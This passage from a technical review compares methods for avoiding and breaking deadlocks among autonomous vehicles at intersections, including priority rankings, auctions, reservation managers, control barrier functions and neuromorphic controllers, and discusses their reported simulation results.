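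For ordinary driving, the evidence is less favourable to interaction modelling. *CarPlanner* (2025) trained a driving planner by reinforcement learning and varied the training horizon and the behaviour of simulated road users separately. Extending the horizon from 1 to 8 seconds improved driving. Planners trained with road users that reacted to the car did worse on all but one measure than those trained with road users that did not. The planner trained with reactive road users had learned to expect pedestrians to yield, so it tried to move forward.

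*INTERACT* (2026) compared many planners on standard driving benchmarks and found a benefit from a different kind of reactive prediction, in which the predicted motion of other road users depends on what the car plans to do. On one benchmark that focuses on interactions, its planner scored 94.65, 3.15 points ahead of the next-best planner, PDM-Closed, which simply extrapolates the other vehicles' current motion. The best competing planner with learned reactive predictions scored slightly below PDM-Closed. These planners differ in many other ways, so the scores do not isolate the value of modelling interaction either. Modelling reactions can apparently help, but a planner that models them poorly may do worse than one that does not model them at all.

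The objection affects the explanation of Kim and colleagues' result more than its practical value. Even if most of the benefit comes from foresight, $V_{GT}$ provides that foresight in a ten-step plan that takes about a tenth of a second to compute, while a 100-step plan takes much longer.

### The same method in a race

Kim and colleagues also ran their two-car race, which rewards leading instead of joint progress, from 100 starts for each combination of planners. The car that started in front was again 10 per cent slower.

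When both cars used $V_{MP}$, the faster car won about half the races. When only the faster car used $V_{GT}$, it won every race, by an average of 8.1 car lengths. When only the slower car used $V_{GT}$, the faster car lost every race and finished 1.4 car lengths behind on average.

When both cars used $V_{GT}$, the faster one consistently won, by about 6.5 car lengths on average. The race described earlier, in which the slower car held its lead, was therefore not typical.

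The difference in time horizon is smaller here. The training games lasted 25 steps, or 2.5 seconds if their steps were as long as the planner's, compared with one second for the plan. $V_{GT}$ also gave higher values to positions close to the racing line, whereas $V_{MP}$ did not depend on the car's position across the track. Some of the advantage of $V_{GT}$ may therefore come from driving a faster line instead of outmanoeuvring the opponent. Running each planner alone on the track would show how much.

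### A learned terminal cost in reactive traffic

All the intersection tests pair cars with identical planners. In *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea among vehicles with different software. Their simulated truck drives on a three-lane motorway, and the surrounding vehicles follow standard car-following and lane-changing models, so they respond to the truck.

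The truck's planner plans one to five steps ahead, with 0.2 seconds per step. It forecasts the other vehicles' motion by extrapolating their current acceleration and treats that forecast as fixed. Hamze and colleagues compared three terminal costs. The first was zero, which ignores everything after the plan. The second came from a rollout, a quick simulation of the next 10 or 20 steps using a simple driving rule. The third was a neural network trained by deep Q-learning in the reactive traffic. As with $V_{GT}$, the short plan relies on a fixed forecast, while the learned cost reflects how other vehicles respond later. Unlike $V_{GT}$, the truck's network was trained on simulated driving rather than solved games.

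Each version drove in 100 simulated episodes of up to five minutes, with noisy measurements of the surrounding traffic. With one-step plans, the truck collided in 86 per cent of episodes when the terminal cost was zero, in 39 or 43 per cent with the rollouts, and in none with the learned cost. But adding one step to the plan also eliminated collisions when the terminal cost was zero, so here too a slightly longer plan removed the most serious failure without any learning.

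The rollout results show that looking further ahead helps only if the predictions are accurate enough. In a separate test with perfect measurements and plans of two to five steps, the truck collided in 1 to 3 per cent of episodes with the 10-step rollout, but in 7 to 15 per cent with the 20-step one. In the rollout, surrounding vehicles could adjust their speed but not change lanes, and the error this causes has more effect the further ahead the simulation runs.

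Hamze and colleagues recommend three-step plans with the learned cost. This version had no collisions and the lowest average driving cost, 329 per step, compared with 754 for five-step plans with a zero terminal cost, but the cost varied so much between episodes that chance could explain the difference. With perfect measurements, the recommended version collided in one episode and had an average cost of 1,015, while the five-step plans with a zero terminal cost had no collisions and averaged 448. With the learned cost, the truck drove more slowly, at about 21.1 metres per second instead of 22.6, and each plan took 92 milliseconds instead of 18.

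One finding by Hamze and colleagues supports Kim's argument that short plans can rely on simple forecasts. They compared constant-acceleration forecasts with a model of how the surrounding drivers would react. One second ahead, the simple forecasts had smaller errors in every direction around the truck. The reactive model introduced errors of its own, such as treating a vehicle at the edge of sensor range as if it had a clear road ahead and would speed up.

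The truck study therefore shows that a learned terminal cost can work among vehicles that do not run the same planner software. It does not test gridlock, because the surrounding traffic is already moving. The truck also never meets a second truck with the same planner and an equal claim to go first. The other drivers are simulated, and neither study includes human drivers.

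## Priority rules, auctions and recovery from deadlock

Priority to the right can leave four cars stuck if they arrive together, one on each road, all going straight. The northbound car waits for the westbound car, the westbound for the southbound, the southbound for the eastbound and the eastbound for the northbound. Although the rule sets an order for every pair of cars whose paths cross, none of the four may go.

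Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, describe such situations with a wait-for graph, a diagram with an arrow from each stopped car to the car it is waiting for. A loop of arrows is a deadlock. No loop can form if every car has a priority number and waits only for cars with higher numbers, because a loop of $k$ cars would then require

$$p_1 < p_2 < \dots < p_k < p_1.$$

Ranking cars by arrival time puts them all in one list, which prevents loops of cars waiting for each other. This assumes that all the cars use the same list, that no two cars tie, and that the first car has a clear road ahead. Priority to the right can create such loops because it compares cars only two at a time.

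Cars that communicate can still deadlock. Cheng and colleagues wrote a program that searches for deadlocks in a driving simulator by changing the cars' routes and starting times. They tested it on Roach, a driving system trained by reinforcement learning, and on OpenCDA, whose cars exchange messages to cooperate. The program searched each of four road layouts for two hours. Over all four, it found an average of 46 deadlocks for Roach and 48 for OpenCDA that people confirmed from the recordings. Because the program deliberately searches for deadlocks, these counts are little guide to how often they would occur in ordinary traffic. However, randomly generated scenarios also produced about 5 deadlocks for Roach and 22 for OpenCDA.

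### Edging forward at random

Human drivers usually break the four-car cycle when one of them edges forward. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2019) includes this behaviour in a model of drivers meant mainly for testing automated vehicles in simulation.

The model makes one car in each pair the leader and the other the follower. The car closer to the entrance leads. If both cars are already inside the intersection, the one closer to its exit leads. If the distances are too similar to tell apart, the car on the right leads. If the cars do not come from neighbouring roads, a car going straight leads one that is turning. If these rules do not determine a leader, both cars are followers and drive cautiously.

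A follower chooses the accelerations that give it the best result in the worst case, whatever the leader does. The leader assumes that the follower will drive this cautiously and picks its own best plan in response. With more than two cars, car $i$ works out the reward $Q_{ij}$ of each possible plan $\gamma_i$ against every other car $j$, and judges the plan by the lowest of these rewards:

$$\gamma_i^* = \arg\max_{\gamma_i}\ \min_{j \neq i}\ Q_{ij}(\gamma_i).$$

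In the four-car cycle, each car leads one neighbour but follows another. The lowest reward for driving on comes from the neighbour it follows, so all four cars stop. A separate procedure then takes over:

1. Find the first car in each lane that has not yet left the junction.
2. If all of these cars are stationary and all have chosen zero acceleration, treat the situation as a deadlock.
3. Let each of them, with a set probability, switch to its smallest forward acceleration, provided that this would not cause a collision if the others stayed still.

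Once one car has moved ahead, the distance rule makes it the leader of every pair it belongs to. If the westbound car goes first, the northbound car no longer has to wait, and the eastbound and then the southbound car can follow. Li and colleagues saw the same clockwise order in a simulation with eight cars, two from each road.

A lower probability of edging forward means fewer conflicting moves but a longer wait. If four cars each move with probability 1/4 at every step, exactly one moves in 42 per cent of steps, and two or more move in 26 per cent. With a probability of 1/10, these figures fall to 29 and 5 per cent.

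Li and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of three, four or five roads and two, four, six, eight or ten cars. A run succeeded if every car got through within 60 seconds without a collision. At junctions of three or four roads, every run with two or four cars succeeded, as did more than 90 per cent of those with up to ten cars. With ten cars and five roads, the success rate fell to 84 per cent. With six cars at a four-way junction, 3 per cent of runs failed, compared with almost half for an earlier method in which cars chose only between stopping and going.

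Most of the collisions happened when two or more cars edged forward at once. Each had checked that its move was safe if the others stayed still. This is the weakness of predict-then-plan again, because the prediction that a neighbour will stay still fails when the neighbour is running the same procedure.

### Ranking cars by driving style

*GamePlan* (Chandra and Manocha, 2021) ranks the front car in each lane before any of them enters the intersection. It observes the traffic for five seconds and gives each driver an aggressiveness score $\zeta$, based on behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and weaving. The drivers then go in order, from most to least aggressive.

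The method treats the scores as bids in a sponsored search auction, the kind that search engines use to sell advertising positions. Going early is the most valuable position. If the car in place $k$ finishes crossing after $t_k$ seconds, its utility is

$$u_k = \frac{\zeta_k}{t_k} - \sum_{j=k}^{K} b_{j+1}\Big(\frac{1}{t_j} - \frac{1}{t_{j+1}}\Big),$$

where $b_{j+1}$ is the next bid down the list and $K$ is the number of places. The first term rewards an early crossing, and the sum is the price of the place.

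Chandra and Manocha prove that no driver gains by bidding anything other than the true score. Suppose two drivers have scores of 3 and 2, and whichever car goes first finishes after 4 seconds and the other after 8. The calmer driver, with the score of 2, gets $2/8 = 0.25$ by going second and pays nothing. Acting more aggressively to go first would bring $2/4 = 0.5$ but require a payment of $3 \times (1/4 - 1/8) = 0.375$, leaving 0.125.

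But nobody collects this payment. Chandra and Manocha interpret it as the risk of moving early, so their result depends on drivers facing exactly the risk that the formula gives. If the real risk is smaller, a driver can get a better place in the crossing order by accelerating towards the junction.

The claim that the method prevents deadlock rests on the scores putting the cars in a single order. The scores are real numbers, so they will almost never be equal, and a random choice settles any tie. Chandra and Manocha also assume that cars cross one at a time, that every car can observe the whole situation, and that an auction program has everyone's score. If each car ran its own copy of the program on slightly different observations, two cars with similar drivers could each rank themselves second. Cars with identical planners are a hard case for this method because they are likely to drive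 similarly.

In simulations with ten cars at a four-way junction, GamePlan led to collisions in 0.6 per cent of runs and deadlocks in 0.2 per cent. In separate tests with two aggressive drivers, its collision rate was 0.7 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for an auction with money and 15.1 per cent for first come, first served. This advantage depends on the assumption that impatient drivers will jump the queue when they get a late place.

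Chandra and Manocha's comparison with Li and colleagues' method is unreliable. They list a success rate of 80 per cent for the method with ten cars, although Li and colleagues reported more than 90 per cent at four-way junctions. Chandra and Manocha's percentages for successes, collisions and deadlocks also add up to more than 100.

GamePlan was also tested with human drivers at a driveway. When an aggressive driver on the road met a cautious driver who was pulling out, the cautious driver gave way, as the method prescribed. Without the method, the same aggressive driver and a third, neutral driver both stopped for eight seconds. Because the aggressive driver met a different person in each run, the difference in outcome may have come from the drivers rather than the method.

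### Ranking cars by time to the junction

Soltani, Levinson and Ramezani (2025), in *Communication-free Distributed Control Algorithm for autonomous vehicles at intersections*, use a ranking that each car can calculate from its own sensors. A car moving at speed $v_i$ at a distance $S_i$ from the entry line has priority

$$p_i = \frac{v_i}{S_i},$$

the inverse of the time it needs to reach the line. For a car that has almost stopped, a small fixed speed replaces $v_i$. A car past the line has infinite priority.

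At every time step, each car works out which conflict zones the cars around it need and assigns each zone to the car with the highest priority. It then predicts when higher-priority cars will leave the zones on its path. If it would enter every zone at least one second after they leave it, it accelerates. Otherwise, it brakes to stop at the entry line.

Soltani and colleagues show by contradiction that this prevents deadlock. If a loop of waiting cars existed, one car in it would have the highest priority. That car would get the zones it needs, so it would not be waiting.

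If two cars have equal priority, each decides at random whether to treat itself as the one in front. Half the time they make the same choice and stay tied, so the chance that the tie lasts five steps is about 3 per cent. If the tie lasts too long, the car that was first to reach an earlier line on the road goes ahead.

Ranking by time can put a moving car ahead of one waiting at the junction. If the small fixed speed is 0.1 metres per second, a stationary car 2 metres from the line has a priority of 0.05, while a car 60 metres away at 12 metres per second has a priority of 0.2. Letting the moving car through avoids an unnecessary stop, but a steady stream of such cars could hold up the stationary one indefinitely. The algorithm therefore has a separate rule favouring cars that have waited too long. In heavy traffic, it also holds cars further back so that groups from the same road can cross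 together.

Soltani and colleagues simulated a four-way junction with traffic peaking at 3,600 vehicles an hour. The average delay was 0.9 seconds, compared with 23.7 seconds when cars claimed conflict zones in order of arrival. The junction could handle at most 6,840 vehicles an hour, compared with 6,680 with traffic lights that adapt to the queues. With traffic peaking at 4,800 vehicles an hour, the queue in one left-turn lane averaged 1.9 vehicles instead of 8.6 with the lights. At a peak of 7,200, above the junction's capacity, the average delay reached three minutes, and some of the busiest lanes had longer queues than with the lights.

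The cars must also agree on the ranking, which is harder with imperfect sensors. When Soltani and colleagues added typical errors of 1 metre in position and 0.5 metres per second in speed, there were still no collisions, but the average delay rose from 0.9 to 1.3 seconds in the lightest traffic and from 4.1 to 8.1 seconds in the middle case.

The proof does not cover two cars that have both passed the entry line and are blocking each other. Both then have infinite priority, and even a clear ranking would not help if the higher-ranked car had no room to move.

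### Deciding who backs up

When two cars block each other inside the junction, as the cars with the maximum-progress cost did, one of them has to reverse. *A-DRIVE* (Aoki and Rajkumar, 2022) provides a procedure for choosing which one.

Deadlocks can occur even among cars that follow a sound set of rules. A car may overshoot the stop line because of a control or positioning error, or two cars whose clocks differ slightly may each calculate that the other arrived first. On a long single-track road, the cars may not detect each other until both have entered.

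In A-DRIVE, each car is in one of six states: not near a junction, approaching, waiting, crossing, in deadlock or yielding. A waiting or crossing car uses its sensors, its map and any messages from other cars to check whether it and the other cars are all waiting for one another. If so, it enters the deadlock state.

Next, a car whose software places it inside the junction has priority over one whose software places it outside. A car that has overshot the stop line without detecting the error therefore backs up, because its software still places it outside.

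If both cars register as inside, the car with the higher yielding cost goes first. For cars that can communicate, the cost is

$$\chi = s\,D + t\,N_f,$$

where $D$ is the distance back to a place where the other car can pass, $N_f$ is the number of cars behind, and $s$ and $t$ are weights. Suppose each metre counts as 1 and each following car as 20. A car with 10 metres to reverse and nobody behind it has a cost of 10. A car with 40 metres to reverse and two cars behind it has a cost of 80, so the first car backs up. If all the cars are outside the junction, as in the four-car cycle, they draw random numbers to decide.

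Cars without a communication link use waiting time instead. Each waits for

$$\Delta = a\,\chi + R$$

seconds before it reverses, where $a$ is a scale factor and $R$ a small random number. Here $\chi$ includes only whether there is a car behind, since sensors may not be able to count a whole queue. The car that can reverse most easily is usually the first to do so. If two cars' times happen to be almost the same, both may back up, and they then have to approach each other again.

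Aoki and Rajkumar tested A-DRIVE on a simulated single-track road 10 to 100 metres long, with up to 800 vehicles an hour in each direction. In the comparison method, the car in the lower-priority lane always backed up, even if it had almost reached the exit. The two methods performed similarly in light traffic. In heavier traffic and on longer stretches, A-DRIVE had shorter average and worst-case delays. These tests show that it helps to consider how hard it would be for each car to yield, but they do not include a four-way junction with several cars stuck in the middle.

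### Reservations from a central manager

A central manager can prevent cars from getting stuck inside the junction by letting a car enter only when its whole path will be free. Dresner and Stone introduced this approach, known as autonomous intersection management, and *Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management* (Au, Shahidi and Stone, 2011) describes how it works. An approaching car sends the manager its expected arrival time, speed and lanes. The manager divides the junction into small tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If no earlier reservation needs the same tiles at the same time, the car gets a reservation and must keep to it. Otherwise it has to ask again.

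This removes one of the four conditions for deadlock, which is that a car holds one piece of road while it waits for another. Au and colleagues report that, in early simulations, the system cut the delay per car by a factor of about 100 compared with traffic lights and stop signs.

The original system handles requests first come, first served. *Fair and Safe* (2025) points out that researchers often use this policy as a stand-in for fairness. But *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) explains that priority depends on who sends a request first. A car on a quiet side road may send repeated requests and be refused each time because cars on the main road have already reserved the tiles it needs. In the worst case, it never gets across.

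In Au and colleagues' solution, the manager collects requests for a short time and then processes them in order of cost, which in their tests is the square of the time the car has been waiting. When a car's cost passes 700, after about 26.5 seconds, the manager stops granting reservations to cars whose paths cross that car's path until the waiting car has a reservation. Au and colleagues prove that every car that keeps asking eventually gets a reservation.

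When the main road was busy and the side road carried 540 vehicles an hour per lane, this policy cut the average delay to less than a third of that under first come, first served. Surprisingly, cars on the main road had fared worst under first come, first served. Only the first car in each lane could request a reservation, so a single car from the side road could hold up several on the main road. The experiment therefore shows that the new policy helps in uneven traffic, but not that it helps in the side-road case that motivated it. When traffic was equally heavy on all roads, the two policies performed almost equally well, with delays under the new policy slightly shorter at intermediate traffic levels and slightly longer at high ones, perhaps because cars had to wait for the next round of processing.

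Guaranteeing that every car will get across doesn't prevent later arrivals from crossing first. Ghori, Adil and colleagues (2025), in *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows*, measure fairness by how often cars cross out of arrival order. Their central controller can penalise each reversal. A stronger penalty preserves the arrival order but breaks up platoons, groups of cars that use the junction more efficiently by crossing close together.

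Connected cars can also agree on who goes first without a manager. In *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks*, each car checks whether it can cross in time, then commits to going or yielding and shares this decision with its neighbours. Because the commitment is fixed, the cars should not keep switching between the two, as they can in a livelock. In simulations of crossing and merging traffic, the last car left the junction earlier than under first come, first served.

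### When one car does not follow the method

The methods differ in what they require from other cars and in how much damage a single exception can do.

| Method | Information needed | If one car does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise leaders (Li and colleagues) | Positions, speeds and routes of nearby cars | The others can replan and give way |
| GamePlan (Chandra and Manocha) | Five seconds of everyone's driving and a shared ranking | The order fails, and a separate planner must prevent a collision |
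| Time to junction (Soltani and colleagues) | Positions, speeds and lanes, from onboard sensors | The others are meant to yield, but no simulation tested this |
| A-DRIVE (Aoki and Rajkumar) | A map, the car's own position, the cars behind it and, if available, messages | An automated car eventually backs up, if it has room |
| Reservations (Au and colleagues) | A link between every car and the manager | A car that enters without a reservation may hit one that has a reservation |

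Li and colleagues simulated such an encounter with three cars. Two followed priority rules, while the third ignored them and judged the others by how cautiously they drove. When one of the rule-following cars stopped to let the other go first, the third car's software classified its driver as timid, so the third car went ahead of the waiting car even though the waiting car had priority. The waiting car gave way and all three got through, but the third car gained a place by ignoring the rules.

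## Controllers that make a standstill unstable

Engineers can break a deadlock by adding randomness to the controller. They can also design it so that any small difference between two deadlocked cars grows until one goes first.

In control theory, a deadlock is an equilibrium of the cars' joint motion, meaning a state that the controllers keep as it is. (This is not the same as a Nash equilibrium.) An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small push, like a ball in a bowl, and unstable if a small push grows, like a ball on a hilltop. Suppose one of two stopped cars is $\delta$ metres closer to the crossing point than the other. Near the equilibrium, this difference changes roughly as

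$$\dot\delta = r\,\delta, \qquad \delta(t) = \delta(0)\,e^{rt}.$$

If $r$ is negative, the difference dies out and the cars stay stuck. If $r$ is positive, it grows into a passing order.

### Control barrier functions

Much of the research on this idea uses control barrier functions (CBFs), mathematical conditions on the control inputs that keep a system inside a safe set of states. Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, use the function

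$$h = D^2 - d_{\min}^2,$$

where $D$ is the distance between two vehicles' centres. The vehicles are safe as long as $h$ is not negative. In its simplest form, the condition is $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$, so the closer the vehicles are, the more slowly they may approach each other. Because their vehicles control acceleration instead of speed, Jankovic and Santillo use a version with a second derivative, $\ddot h + 5\dot h + 6h \ge 0$.

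At each instant, the controller takes the acceleration the vehicle would choose if nobody were in the way and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the condition. This is an optimisation problem, but a much smaller one than in MPC because the controller does not plan ahead.

Whether the cars get stuck depends on whose inputs the controller can change. Take the northbound and westbound cars again, $a$ and $b$ metres short of the crossing point, and suppose for simplicity that they control their speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$ directly. The condition becomes

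$$a v_1 + b v_2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma h.$$

If each car adjusts only its own speed and treats the other as stationary, the northbound car may drive at up to $\gamma h/2a$ and the westbound car at up to $\gamma h/2b$. Both limits fall to zero as $h$ does, so the cars stop $d_{\min}$ apart. If one was slightly ahead, it stops slightly closer to the crossing point and stays there. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) divides the equilibria of decentralised CBF controllers into states inside the safe set and states on its boundary, and this standstill is on the boundary.

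A central controller can change both speeds together. Slowing the northbound car by 1 metre per second reduces the left-hand side by $a$, and slowing the westbound car by the same amount reduces it by $b$. The smallest overall correction therefore slows the car that is further away more. If both cars would prefer to drive at speed $v_0$, then at the minimum distance the controller sets

$$v_1 = v_0\,\frac{b(b-a)}{d_{\min}^2}, \qquad v_2 = v_0\,\frac{a(a-b)}{d_{\min}^2}.$$

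Two cars that are exactly level stay still. But if the northbound car is slightly closer, it moves forward and the westbound car backs up, which increases the difference. With $v_0$ at 5 metres per second and $d_{\min}$ at 5 metres, $r$ is about 1.4 per second, so a lead of 1 centimetre becomes 1 metre in a little over three seconds. The car that is behind must be able to reverse, although a controller that acts earlier may only need to slow it down.

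### Computing everyone's input

The central controller needs to know every vehicle's preferred acceleration, which is how it would accelerate if no other vehicle were in the way. Without communication, a car can measure how its neighbours are moving but not what acceleration they would prefer. Jankovic and Santillo compare several ways to cope with the missing information.

Under two of the policies, each vehicle adjusts only its own acceleration, taking full responsibility for avoiding a collision under one and half under the other. Under a third, each vehicle computes accelerations for all the vehicles, using zero for the preferences it does not know, and applies only its own.

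The predictor-corrector policy, which Santillo and Jankovic (2020) introduced in *Collision Free Navigation with Interacting, Non-Communicating Obstacles*, also computes everyone's acceleration on board each vehicle. Vehicle $i$ then compares the acceleration $u_{ij}^*$ that it computed for neighbour $j$ with the acceleration $u_j$ that it observes:

$$\hat w_j = u_j - u_{ij}^*.$$

It includes this difference in its next calculation, 50 milliseconds later.

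The formulas for two vehicles show why this works so well. As long as there is no conflict, each vehicle computes an acceleration of zero for the other, so the difference $\hat w_j$ equals the other vehicle's preferred acceleration. Each vehicle has therefore measured the other's preferred acceleration, the quantity it was missing, by the time a conflict begins. If both use the method, they choose the same accelerations as the central controller would, apart from a delay of one time step.

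Jankovic and Santillo tested the policies on five simulated round robots with a radius of 2 units, in a circular area with a radius of 11. The robots could accelerate in any direction and had to reach random destinations. They ran each policy from the same 100 sets of starting positions, for up to 100 seconds per run. The robots had gridlocked in every run that was unfinished by then.

| Policy | Average time to finish (s) | Runs gridlocked | Runs with an infeasible step | Runs gridlocked with an added safety margin |
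|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | 13.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own input only, full responsibility | 17.4 | 3 | 27 | 11 |
| Own input only, half responsibility | 17.3 | 4 | 32 | 5 |
| Everyone's inputs, no correction | 14.6 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Predictor-corrector | 12.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average times leave out the gridlocked runs, so the three policies that gridlocked look faster than they were. The slowest successful run took 85 seconds with half responsibility and 24 seconds with the predictor-corrector.

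The last column shows that keeping robots further apart can increase gridlock. In the first set of runs, robots with full responsibility sometimes overlapped, with centres as close as 3.6 units although their radii add up to 4. Jankovic and Santillo then increased the required distance for each policy according to its worst violation. This largely prevented collisions, but gridlock under full responsibility rose from 3 runs to 11. Three or four gridlocks against none could be due to chance, but 11 against none is hard to attribute to chance.

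The policy without correction never ran out of valid solutions, yet it gridlocked in four runs.

A follow-up by Jankovic, Santillo and Wang, *Multiagent Systems With CBF-Based Controllers* (2023), connects these results to stability by analysing two vehicles that must settle their passing order at an intersection. Gridlock occurred under the policies with stable equilibria but not under those with unstable equilibria. This is a correlation across a handful of policies, but the calculation for the northbound and westbound cars suggests a mechanism.

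For two vehicles, Santillo and Jankovic prove that any violation of the predictor-corrector's safety condition is at most roughly proportional to the time step. The bound holds even if the other vehicle does not use the method, but they have no such proof for larger groups. Each vehicle also has to estimate its neighbours' accelerations from changes in their measured speed.

### Building the instability into the controller

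Sinhmar and colleagues object that the CBF research explains why some controllers avoid gridlock but does not show how to design one that makes a standstill unstable. They add that it relies on central information or on computing every vehicle's actions together. Their controller, neuromorphic decision dynamics, uses only the positions and velocities that a vehicle can observe. It is named for its response, which rises sharply, holds and then returns to rest, like a nerve cell's.

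Each vehicle keeps to its path and changes only its speed. It has two internal variables. The decision $z_i$ is positive when the vehicle should speed up and negative when it should slow down, and the attention $A_i$ sets how strongly the evidence of a conflict affects that decision. With the damping constants set to 1, which Sinhmar and colleagues suggest as a starting point, the equations are

$$\tau_z \dot z_i = -z_i + \tanh(A_i E_i),$$

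$$\tau_A \dot A_i = -A_i + A_0 + \kappa z_i^2.$$

The term $-z_i$ pulls the decision back to zero, where the vehicle drives at its normal speed. The evidence $E_i$ pushes it away from zero. Attention starts at $A_0$ and rises as the decision becomes stronger, which helps the vehicle stick to its decision.

The evidence comes from projected arrival times:

$$E_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ij}\,\tanh\big(k(t_j - t_i)\big).$$

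Here $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the times until the two vehicles enter the contested stretch of road, calculated from the straight-line projection described earlier. If vehicle $i$ is due to arrive first, the term is positive and the vehicle speeds up. The pressure $p_{ij}$ is close to 1 if the vehicles are heading for a dangerous encounter and close to 0 if they will pass well clear. The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1 and are larger for conflicts in which the vehicle is due to arrive second, so that a car between two others still responds to the one it should let through.

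The equations form a loop. A decision changes the vehicle's speed, the speed changes the projected arrival times, and the arrival times change the evidence behind the next decision. A small difference grows only if this loop is stronger than the damping.

For two cars that are due to arrive together in $t$ seconds, the calculation is short. Suppose a small decision $z$ changes a car's speed by the fraction $\nu z$. Its arrival time then changes by $-t\nu z$, and the evidence for car 1 is

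$$E_1 = p\,k\,t\,\nu\,(z_1 - z_2).$$

Car 2 has the same evidence with the opposite sign. The difference $z_1 - z_2$ grows if

$$\lambda = 2\,p\,k\,t\,\nu \;>\; \lambda^* = \frac{1}{A_0}.$$

Below this threshold, both decisions fade and the cars keep their normal speeds. Above it, the state of indecision is unstable.

### How a tenth of a second grows

Suppose two cars are about 30 metres short of the contested stretch and travelling at 5 metres per second, so $t$ is 6 seconds. Sinhmar and colleagues' tuning guide gives a pressure of about 0.86 for a dangerous encounter and a starting attention of 1.55, which puts the threshold at 0.645. With $k = 1$ per second and $\nu = 0.25$, $\lambda$ is 2.58, four times the threshold. If the cars were going to pass well clear of each other, with a pressure of 0.05, $\lambda$ would be 0.15, which is below the threshold, and neither car would react.

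How fast the difference grows also depends on how quickly the cars respond. If the decision and the car's speed both have a response time $\tau$ of half a second, the growth rate is

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda/\lambda^*} - 1}{\tau} = 2 \text{ per second}.$$

Let the northbound car be half a metre ahead, so that it is due to arrive 0.1 seconds earlier. After half a second, the projected difference is 0.24 seconds, and after one second it is 0.7. (The real growth would be somewhat slower, because this calculation ignores the shrinking distance and the flattening of the tanh curves.)

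Suppose the northbound car ends up driving 20 per cent faster than normal and the westbound car 20 per cent slower. With a required distance of 5 metres and a right-angle crossing, the contested stretch is 10 metres long. The northbound car leaves it before the westbound car enters only if both were more than 20 metres short of it when their speeds diverged. If they were only 10 metres short, the westbound car would have to brake much harder or stop, so vehicles have to detect each other early.

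The feedback also weakens as the cars approach the contested stretch, because $\lambda$ is proportional to $t$. In this example, it falls below the threshold 1.5 seconds before they reach the stretch, so this mechanism will not separate two cars that are still exactly level at that time.

An exact tie is still a problem in theory, because if two identical cars are perfectly level, the evidence is zero for both and Qi and colleagues' proof about identical planners still applies. In practice, sensor noise or a slight difference in timing is enough to start the growth, but a smaller difference takes longer to grow. At a growth rate of 2 per second, an initial difference ten times smaller adds 1.15 seconds, or almost 6 metres of road.

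In a larger group, each vehicle's speed can affect the evidence of several others. A matrix describes these effects, and its largest eigenvalue takes the place of $\lambda$. The corresponding eigenvector gives the pattern in which vehicles start to speed up or slow down. In an example from Sinhmar and colleagues with three vehicles that all conflict with one another, the largest eigenvalue is 2.75, above a threshold of 2.2, and the eigenvector is about (0.79, −0.58, −0.21). Vehicle 1 speeds up, vehicle 2 slows down most and vehicle 3 slows down a little, so the order is 1, 3, 2. Once vehicles 1 and 3 no longer conflict, vehicle 3 speeds up too, because it only has to stay ahead of vehicle 2. If the first small disturbance had gone the other way, the order would have been 2, 3, 1.

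### What the proof guarantees

Sinhmar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the vehicles always keep the required distance and clear all their conflicts in finite time. Each group of conflicting vehicles forms a passing order without loops, because every vehicle that yields is driving at a smaller fraction of its normal speed than the one it yields to. The priority numbers described earlier rule out loops in the same way. The guarantees also cover vehicles that join later, and the controller's settings do not depend on the number of vehicles.

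The conditions matter as much as the result:

- Every vehicle runs the controller, and changes of speed alone can resolve the conflicts.
- The paths do not meet head-on or at very shallow angles.
- Each vehicle has a limited number of neighbours and detects them early enough to settle an order and, if necessary, stop.
- Some small asymmetry gives the instability something to amplify.

Sinhmar and colleagues acknowledge that a small asymmetry makes the vehicles leave the tie but does not by itself limit how long this takes. The finite time therefore depends partly on their assumption that the disturbance is always large enough for an order to form within a fixed time.

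The controller does not cover head-on encounters, which is awkward at a junction when two cars facing each other both intend to turn left. They approach on nearly parallel lines, and the projected crossing point appears only when one of them starts to turn, which may leave too little road to settle which car goes first. The maximum-progress planners always gridlocked in this manoeuvre. The controller also can't free two cars that are already blocking each other inside the junction, and then needs a new route from a separate path planner.

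### Simulations and six small robots

Sinhmar and colleagues simulated groups of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 32 car-like robots, with 50 random scenarios for each group size. In all 250 runs, every robot reached its goal, stayed on its path and kept at least 0.7 metres from the others. Larger groups took longer to finish. The paths always crossed at angles of at least 70 degrees, so these runs do not test shallow merges.

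Of the four other methods tested in the same scenarios, *LIVEPOINT*, whose speed formula appeared earlier, did best, but its success rate was well below 100 per cent and fell as the groups grew. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), in which robots share the responsibility for avoiding one another, did worse, as did a centralised and a decentralised CBF controller.

The poor result for the central CBF controller seems to contradict Jankovic and Santillo, whose central controller never gridlocked. The difference is probably due to the robots. Jankovic and Santillo prove that their central problem always has a solution for robots that can accelerate in any direction, but car-like robots cannot move sideways. The groups of car-like robots were also up to six times as large.

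Two further tests used 15 robots each. In one, the robots started around a circle and headed for roughly opposite points; in the other, streams of robots crossed. The table gives the number of pairs of robots, out of 105, that came closer together than the safety distance.

| Method | Circle | Crossing streams |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic decision dynamics | 0 | 0 |
| *LIVEPOINT* | 6 | 15 |
| ORCA | 9 | 20 |
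| Decentralised CBF controller | 16 | 41 |

The robots in these two tests had unlimited sensing range, which gave the new controller as much time as possible to settle an order.

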